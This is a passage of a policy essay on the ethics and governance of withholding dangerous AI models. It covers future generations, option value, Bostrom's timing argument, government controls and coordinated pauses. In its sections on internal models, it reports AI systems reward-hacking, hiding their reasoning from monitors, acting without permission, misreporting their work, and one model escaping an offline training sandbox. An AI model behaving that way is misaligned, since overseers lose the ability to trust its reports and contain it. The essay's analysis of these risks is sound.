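Solow's view can permit even a permanent loss if something makes up for it. Suppose releasing a capability forces later people to spend 5 a year on extra security forever, but also leads to discoveries worth 8 a year to them. They gain 3 a year overall, so Solow's rule allows the release. Someone who thinks each generation has a right to secure software in particular would forbid it. Neither view permits a disaster that kills everyone, because discoveries can't compensate people who aren't there to use them.

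### Whom does a release wrong?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* raises a problem for the view that present choices can wrong people in the distant future. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Large changes affect when people meet and have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive owes their existence to those changes. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would exist even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

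Suppose a developer releases a dangerous capability now, and a woman born in 2090 lives in a less secure world as a result. If the developer had held back, her parents would probably never have met, and she wouldn't have existed. So as long as her life is worth living, the release hasn't made her worse off. Wolf, in *Intergenerational Justice*, describes a familiar view on which every injustice has a victim with a well-founded complaint, but it is hard to find such a victim in this case.

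This is the non-identity problem, and philosophers have replied to it in several ways.

| Reply | What it implies about the release |
|---|---|
| Compare outcomes, not individuals (Parfit) | Wrong if whoever lives in 2090 is worse off than whoever would have lived instead |
| People can have rights against an act that gave them life (James Woodward) | Wrong if it violates a right of the people who come to exist |
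| Harm means falling below a decent standard (Lukas Meyer) | Wrong if it leaves people without enough |
| Accept the conclusion (David Boonin) | It wrongs nobody in 2090 |

Parfit's reply works well when the same number of people will live either way. It is much harder to extend to cases where the numbers differ, and he never found a principle for those cases that satisfied him. Extinction is the extreme case, because we have to decide whether it is bad that happy people never exist.

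Woodward's example is an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his rights. Similarly, a woman in 2090 might have a right not to be exposed to a preventable epidemic, even if she would never have existed without the decision that caused the epidemic. It is hard to say exactly which rights future people have.

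Meyer's standard fits the word "enough" in Locke's proviso. But it allows any decline that stops above the threshold, so most of the damage that a permanently less secure internet might do would not count. Boonin's position is consistent, though few people who worry about the future will accept it easily.

The non-identity problem also has less force here than it may seem. It doesn't apply to people already alive, who would suffer most of the harm from attacks in the next few years. It also weakens the case for release as much as the case for restriction. If someone in 2090 dies of a disease because a developer held back a cure long ago, that person wouldn't have existed if the developer had released it. A developer that dismisses harms to future people on these grounds can't count the benefits to them either.

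### The value of waiting to learn

A developer often doesn't know whether a release would do permanent harm. Economists have studied a similar problem with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing land and preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners can still build the road later if they preserve the forest now, but they can't get the forest back once they build. If they only compare their best estimates of the costs and benefits today, they will build too often, because they leave out what they could learn by waiting.

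Suppose a release would gain 30 with probability 0.8 and lose 100 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 24 − 20 = 4, so a developer that has to decide today should release. If the developer can instead wait to find out whether the capability is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit by 10%, it will release only if the capability is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 × 0.9 = 21.6, which is 17.6 more than releasing today.

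Economists call the value of this information quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form that amounts to

E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold])

where E means the expected value and withholding is worth 0. The first term is what the developer expects if it chooses after learning the truth, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now. Here they are 24 and 4, a difference of 20, and the delay costs 2.4 of that. The result doesn't depend on any special dislike of risk. A developer that cares only about the average outcome should still wait.

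A rival may release the same capability while the developer waits. If this happens with probability q, and the rival's release also has an expected value of 4, waiting is worth 21.6 × (1 − q) + 4q. That is 17.6 × (1 − q) more than releasing at once.

| Chance that a rival releases first | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.6 |
| 25% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 8.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0 |

Waiting never does worse than releasing in this table, because the rival's release is no worse than the developer's own would have been. But a careless rival's release might have an expected value of −9. If the developer could have prevented that by releasing first, waiting would do worse on average when q was above about 58%. A developer's own release rarely stops a rival's, though, and is more likely to leave the world with two dangerous models.

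Delay also gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses. In the example, a developer that waits and learns nothing releases late, for 3.6 instead of 4. But the test doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time in both cases, waiting is worth about 17.6. With these numbers, a test that is right more than 56% of the time makes waiting better than releasing immediately.

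The case for waiting depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If the developer could withdraw its model at the first sign of trouble and lose 10 instead of 100, releasing now would be worth 24 − 2 = 22, slightly more than waiting. This favours hosting the model over publishing its weights, because the developer can't withdraw published weights.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is only partly true of AI. A developer can run tests in private, but some kinds of misuse may become apparent only after people start using the model. Giving a small group access lets the developer learn from use while it can still stop.

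It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the result depended much more on how people valued the forests. The same is probably true of AI. If the loss were 50 instead of 100, the value of immediate release would rise from 4 to 14, and the gain from waiting would fall to 7.6.

### What a delay costs

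Waiting can also cause losses that nobody can undo. If a filter on biology questions delays a treatment that would have saved 1,000 lives a month by four months, 4,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Their loss is total, even though the average loss in the example is 10%.

Withholding a model may also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who look for substitutes for a model they can't get. Its baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain one and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. Open release would give access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so it would help defenders more.

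That comparison leaves out casual attackers, who could hardly find a substitute on their own and would gain the most from a release. Commey includes them in his full model, along with a separate penalty for a release that can't be undone. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to open weights with few safeguards, is best under some assumptions. He also assumes the acquisition times, so the model mainly shows what a developer would need to measure.

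People not yet born usually lose much less from a short delay than from a permanent harm. Suppose a cure would save a million lives a year and a restriction delays it by one year. A million people die, but everyone who falls ill after that year still gets the cure. A virus that kills 10,000 people a year kills as many in a century, and continues to kill after that.

The delayed cure would instead be the greater loss if later scientists found a vaccine after 30 years, because the virus would have killed 300,000 people by then. The comparison also depends on whether deaths in the distant future count as much as deaths now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 10,000 deaths a year forever count for about as much as 333,000 deaths today, which is again fewer than a million. Rawls rejected this sort of discounting because he thought people don't matter less just because they live later.

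### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom gives an extreme version of the argument that delay does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, and this holds for any x below about 97%.

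Launching now may still be worse than launching later, because safety research can reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays.

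| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it progresses very quickly, the wait doesn't need to be long.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps withhold full deployment for months or a few years. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company is using up its lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban might last much longer. He worries that people could keep postponing the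 launch until a temporary pause became permanent.

Much of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling, but can delay by only 12 months before a rival might overtake it. In his main scenario, the company must cut the danger from its final model by a factor of 57. If it uses all its computing power for safety research, this takes at least 17 months. It has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If the research were half as productive, it would need 34 months, so it couldn't stay within both the risk and delay limits.

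Gan proposes that the company do its safety research first and then start its original development path late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a one-year delay lets it keep up the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments about AI, so they are better evidence that the order of the work matters than that the risk would be 8%.

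Bostrom's argument also applies much less to some capabilities than to others. Finding software flaws won't cure ageing, so a company gives up very few of the lives in his calculation if it restricts only its models' hacking skills. It might give up many if it stops training general models.

Critics' main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He does so openly and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that this perspective is the correct one. His 2003 work on delay, which did count future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. A 97% risk of extinction can look acceptable only if the loss of everyone who might have lived later is given no weight.

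Some readers found the 97% figure hard to accept even when counting only people alive now. Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to a plan that killed 97% of humanity so that the rest could live that long.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown reckless advice, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence,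 and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Even a worldwide vote would leave out people not yet born, so the voters would have to decide how much weight to give them.

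## Whether a private company may make this decision

In April 2026, Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos Preview, and the people affected had no vote. A company can be right about a model's danger and still have no right to decide for other people. It can also make the decision legitimately and then profit privately from a model it calls too dangerous for the public. This raises three separate questions: whether a restriction is right, whether this company may impose it, and whether the company may keep using what it denies to others.

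Whether the restriction is right depends mostly on harm and lead time, whoever imposes it. A company's right to impose it seems to follow from Vallentyne's view that the Lockean proviso doesn't cover things people have made. On that view, a developer needs no more permission to withhold its own model than a baker needs to stop selling bread. But the developer, unlike the baker, also decides which hospitals can find the security flaws in their computers first. A company doesn't have to give reasons for such decisions or hear appeals, as a public body with that power normally would.

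### A private supply of dynamite

The company's own use is harder to defend. Suppose the ten families who closed the reef had banned explosives for everyone else but kept using them themselves. They would have less competition for the fish, and the coral would still die. They couldn't defend this with Schmidtz's argument, which justifies keeping people out only on the ground that doing so leaves something for those who come later.

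A developer that withholds a model and uses it internally isn't quite in their position, since using a model doesn't deplete it. Spafford's standard asks whether outsiders are worse off than they would be if the owner didn't exist. By that standard, outsiders lose nothing when a company proves theorems in private, but they do lose something when its models break into their computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have been better off if those models had never existed, so internal use can violate the proviso even on a lenient reading.

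Internal use may also help the developer pull ahead. Suppose a withheld model lets its developer do research one and a half times as fast. In six months the company does nine months' work, so a four-month lead over its competitors grows to seven. Defenders might benefit, because they would have more time to prepare before competitors matched the next dangerous capability. But the developer would also reach that capability sooner, and would again decide who may use it.

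### What the companies keep inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to reserve their best models for internal use.

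Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety limits. Developers used to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people checking it. If so, staff can't rely on such a model's account of what it is doing.

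AI companies still use the models they have not released. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Anonymous sources are hard to weigh, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic's reply supports the main point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first long stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, but that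 doesn't address the worry about internal use.

Anthropic announced a pause on general release six days after the article appeared. By the company's own reasoning, the pause does not reduce the danger of internal use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

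Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that during tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

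OpenAI kept the model and expects to use it as the base for further reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

The reason for withholding a model affects whether its developer may keep using it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what attackers might do with it. A developer can fairly exempt itself from that kind of restriction if it knows its staff and guards the model well. But the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour, which an OpenAI engineer would encounter just as a customer would. To justify using such a model internally, the company would have to show that it can contain the model better than its customers could.

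An incident on 20 September suggests how well OpenAI could do this. A different internal model, which was supposed to work offline during training, exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A customer might never have noticed. Still, a model that can break into computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

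Building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base is different from deploying the model. Further training may be the only way to correct the model's faults, though later models built on that base could inherit them. OpenAI plans to study what causes the faults, but outsiders will have to rely on its account of the findings unless someone independent can investigate too.

### Danger as an advertisement

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells investors and future customers how powerful the product is. Schneier made this complaint about Project Glasswing. Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made it too, calling Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" before he announced that OpenAI would offer its own GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders". Altman may have changed his mind once his company had a similar model, or he may have decided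 that restricting access was effective marketing.

Government restrictions can have the same effect. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls the American government's intervention in June a coup for the industry, because customers will later be able to buy something that officials had thought nobody should have.

A restriction can be justified even if the company wants the publicity, but that motive makes the company's claims of danger less reliable. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are too dangerous for open release. If a company calls all 30 dangerous, and also half of the 70 safe ones to attract attention, it will be right in 30 of 65 cases, or 46%. An outside tester with nothing to sell might flag 27 of the dangerous models and seven of the safe ones, and would be right in 27 of 34 cases, or 79%.

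The marketing explanation doesn't fit GPT-6.1 Astra well. Saying that a model ignores its instructions and misreports its work is poor advertising, and OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. The explanation fits better when a company announces a spectacular capability, gives few details and sells access soon afterwards.

### People who aren't on the list

A large software company has staff to apply for access to a restricted model and lawyers to negotiate the terms, and it may already be the developer's customer. A volunteer who maintains a small program has none of these advantages, and neither does an independent researcher who wants to check the developer's claims and may embarrass it.

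Developers can rightly reply that a model is less likely to leak if fewer organisations have access to it, though Machine Herald notes that an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos anyway. But the lower risk of a leak doesn't justify leaving small organisations undefended. A developer can run the model on their code and send them the flaws it finds, without giving them access. Anthropic already does this for open-source projects, but maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

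A list of flaws isn't enough for researchers to study the model. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that its author admits is partly speculative, suggests giving academics less restricted access under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would still choose the academics, so someone else should probably have a say in the choice.

The companies could also sell what a withheld model produces. Business Today describes a proposal to give outsiders access through business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing the model's full capabilities. More people would benefit, but the developer would decide which sciences the best models serve, and outsiders could not easily challenge that decision.

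### What outsiders can't check

The public usually learns about an unreleased model when the company shows off a result, an employee talks to a reporter, or the model breaks into someone's computers. None of these gives a fair picture of what the model can do. After Mills's article appeared, US congressman Greg Casar argued that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

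A company may also withhold what it has learned about safety. The forum post lists several possible reasons: safer models sell better, a competitor could use the research to improve its own products, and a paper about an unsolved problem looks bad. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while a current researcher there said that most of its work on catastrophic risks is published. The post suggests that work probably goes unpublished mostly for dull reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper.

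If a company withholds a useful safety technique along with the model, a rival may reach the same capability and release it without that protection, which would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Some secrecy is still necessary, since a description of an unpatched flaw or of a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. That is a reason to keep such details from the public, but not from an inspector who has agreed to keep them confidential.

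Secrecy is most worrying when it hides power. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could suddenly give someone enormous power while bypassing the existing means of democratic oversight. He discusses this mainly as a danger from governments, but his warning also seems to apply to a company that has a far better model than anyone else's and lets only its own staff use it. Handing the decision to a government would not necessarily spread the power more widely.

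### When the government chose the users

The American government took over part of the decision on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding, with a classified test, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

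The scheme is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, cautioned that companies could nevertheless come to feel they must comply.

It took less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, because Anthropic shut off both models |
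| 26 June | Cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies |
| 26 June | Had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 at launch | About 20 organisations |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on Anthropic's models | The public again, for Fable 5, from 1 July |
| 7 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 | The public, with launch set for 9 July |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after Fable 5's release, and also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

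A senior official gave a very different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's unwillingness to deal with the problem. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders could hardly judge who was right. DW reported that the government lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to measures that included proactively looking for security risks.

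OpenAI's case was the first in which the American government asked a company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who describe a call in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned Altman against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI complied but objected in public. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad.

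Foreign defenders fared badly under the freeze. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, and that Anthropic still had to work with officials to readmit Project Glasswing's overseas partners. At least for those few weeks, official control was less even-handed than the company's own list. Investors also complained that the freeze gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up.

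The administration's process was no more open. It finished its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the framework was still secret in October. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies had read the rules and that open-source developers were largely left out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing and asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect a British institute that tests American models.

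The administration then moved back towards trusting the companies. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. It calls for internal controls, audits, third-party evaluations and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies later agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

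### Why the developer may have to decide anyway

Somebody has to act before a government can, and the developer is the first to know about a model's faults. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in its own tests. An official who didn't know about them could not have ordered OpenAI to hold the model back because of them. A developer's knowledge has limits, especially if its models hide their reasoning, but in the first days it will usually know more than anyone else.

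Law also moves slowly. Trump acted quickly, and he still signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Amodei, who is arguing for regulation, says Congress can take several years to act. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the main risks.

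In June the government acted within three days of a release, but it did so by emergency directive, with little explanation, and reversed itself in under three weeks. Rules made with hearings and published reasons take longer, and would come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

These arguments support only a temporary power. A passer-by who smells gas may block the street until the fire brigade arrives, because she noticed the gas first and an explosion can't be undone. She may not keep the street closed for a year, charge her friends to pass through, or reserve it for her own use. Much the same applies to a developer that restricts a capability before anyone else can judge the danger.

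### Terms both sides could accept

People who distrust the companies and people who want them to restrict dangerous capabilities could probably agree on some conditions.

A developer should publish in advance which test results will lead it to restrict a capability and what would lead it to lift the restriction. That makes it harder for the company to announce a danger just to get attention. Supporters of restriction give up very little, because the developer can publish the threshold while keeping the test questions secret. If it published the questions, it or a rival could train a model to get the right score.

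Someone outside the company should check the results. The Accord's auditors are a start, though a company that hires its own auditor can replace one it dislikes. Amodei proposes compulsory testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, which is sensible given that his company had just been in a dispute with the administration or soon would be.

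A restriction should also have an expiry date, after which the developer must justify it again. In the earlier example, a restriction that ended after four months, as soon as a careless rival caught up, left the world 13 better off. Every further month would leave the public 3 worse off and prevent nothing, so the gain would fall to 7 after six months and become a loss of 11 after a year. A company that earns money from exclusive access has no reason to notice that the time is up, so the expiry date shouldn't depend on the company noticing.

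Defenders of any size or nationality need access, or at least the results of a search for flaws. A developer could publish its criteria for admitting users and let an outside body hear appeals from those it rejects. Appeals would limit the harm of favouritism, since a security company that competes with the developer could challenge a rejection. For small maintainers, a shared service would often be enough. The June order sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates searches, confirms the flaws found and helps distribute patches.

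The hardest condition to agree on is a limit on the developer's own use of a withheld model. A complete ban on internal use would lead some companies to release the model instead. Suppose a company would earn 50 by releasing a model, 30 by withholding it but using it internally, and nothing by withholding it without using it. The ban would increase the income the company gives up by withholding the model from 20 to 50. It would also stop companies from using the model to repair software and from studying its faults, which are much of the reason to have it.

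A better rule would depend on how the company uses the model. The company could test the model for safety and use it to find and fix flaws, provided an outsider has checked how that work is monitored. Before using the model to build more powerful ones, or to make products that its customers' competitors can't match, the company would need an outside reviewer to agree that the danger it cites doesn't also arise inside the company. OpenAI's plan to build on GPT-6.1 Astra would go through that review. If the company profits from being the only one with the capability, it could spend part of the profit on repairs for people who aren't on its list, much as Steiner and Otsuka would have an appropriator compensate those who lose out.

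Some people would reject even these terms. The employees who want to stop training altogether would say that a reviewer can't make an uncontrollable model safe to use. If Mills's sources are right about hidden reasoning, the reviewer might be fooled along with the staff. People who think everyone should have equal access to AI would object to any list.

The terms also need someone to enforce them. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause training, and the six companies can leave the Accord whenever they like. A statute like the one Amodei proposes would bind them, but the blocking power he proposes covers deployment, and he doesn't say whether that includes a company's internal use of a model.

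## Restriction agreed among several developers

Nobody can force the six companies to keep to the White House Accord, but people have sometimes kept such agreements for centuries without outside enforcement. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many that avoided Hardin's tragedy without private ownership or state control. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

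### Eight principles from villages and fisheries

The farmers of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, formed an association in 1483 to manage their high pasture. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up in summer than his hay could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count a farmer's cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for fishing spots and then moved one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn had come would arrive early and notice anyone cheating.

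Ostrom derived eight principles from groups that lasted and groups that fell apart. Three researchers reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for them. Frontier AI so far meets few of the principles.

| Ostrom's principle | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Nobody has settled which models count as "frontier", and new developers can appear anywhere |
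| The rules suit local conditions | Companies build models differently, so one limit may bind them unequally |
| Most people who live under the rules can help change them | Three companies are planning a standards body, while smaller developers have little say |
| Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, and all six Accord companies have agreed to hire auditors |
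| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | The Accord has no penalties |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No such procedure exists |
| The government lets the group make its own rules | American antitrust law may forbid the most important ones |
| In large systems, small groups fit inside larger ones | Company policies, the Accord and an international declaration exist side by side, with little to connect them |

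Monitoring has advanced furthest, but the incentives are worse than in Törbel, where the village official earned more when he caught someone. An auditor hired by an AI company may lose the client if it reports a violation. AI developers also can't see into each other's data centres, so they can't watch one another for free as Alanya's fishers did.

Penalties are harder. A group of developers could publicize a breach, then cut the offender off from shared warnings about attacks, and finally expel it. But while a farmer who lost his place in Törbel's association also lost his grazing, a developer that leaves an AI agreement can immediately resume what the agreement forbade. So the group has to offer its members something they would lose by leaving.

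### Pooling an oil field

American oil companies faced the same problem with much more money at stake. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever pumps it up, even if it has flowed in from under a neighbour's land. Companies above the same field therefore drilled close to their boundaries and pumped as fast as they could. This wasted the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface and left a lot of oil stuck in the rock. After prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price there fell from about a dollar a barrel to a few cents at its lowest. In August 1931 the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells.

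The remedy is unitization, in which the companies hand the whole oil field to one operator and divide the proceeds by agreed shares, so nobody gains by pumping first. Suppose two companies would each recover 10 million barrels by racing, and a single operator would recover 40 million. Any split that gives each company more than a quarter of the total is better for both than racing.

The companies may still not agree on the split, because each knows its own wells best and suspects the other of exaggerating. In 1947 the economist Joe Bain found that companies had fully unitized only about a dozen of some 3,000 American fields. Oklahoma passed a law in 1945 that let a large majority of a field's owners force the rest to join, but Texas never passed a general one. By 1975 field-wide units produced 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's.

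The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, only companies with access to an oil field can pump its oil, but a developer anywhere can build a capability from scratch, so an agreement among everyone who has it today may not include everyone who will have it next year. Second, unitization increases the amount of oil recovered, which gives the companies more to share, while a pause in AI development mostly benefits people who might otherwise have suffered an attack, and they aren't paying the companies for it.

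Oklahoma's law is a relevant precedent for AI. Even a dozen oil companies with a shared interest often needed a law to bind the last few holdouts, so AI developers may well need one too.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a detailed plan for AI developers, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists its steps:

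1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

A developer that reports a failure under this plan doesn't fall behind, because its competitors have to stop too, so it has less reason to hide a bad result. But one mistaken result can stop everyone. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and the test wrongly fails a harmless model 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without a quick second test, developers would soon lose patience with the plan.

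Developers could follow a scheme of tests and pauses voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign a formal agreement. They could also all hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. A government could make the scheme compulsory.

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. According to Felstead, the company wants such a pause to include well-resourced developers in several countries. It also wants them to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. Those conditions resemble Ostrom's principles about boundaries, monitors and disputes, but they leave out penalties.

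### Paying a laggard to stop

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, studies a different arrangement, in which the leading developer or country shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up a dangerous line of work in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons. Members of an arrangement like this have something to lose by leaving.

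Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser nothing, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Racing also carries a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 80 = 56, and the laggard's is 0.7 × 20 = 14.

If the laggard drops out, the leader can slow down, and the risk of disaster falls to 10%. The leader gives the laggard discoveries that are worth 20 to the laggard and cost the leader 10 in lost sales. The laggard now expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the leader expects 0.9 × 90 = 81. Both do better because disaster is less likely and because the leader can share knowledge without giving it up.

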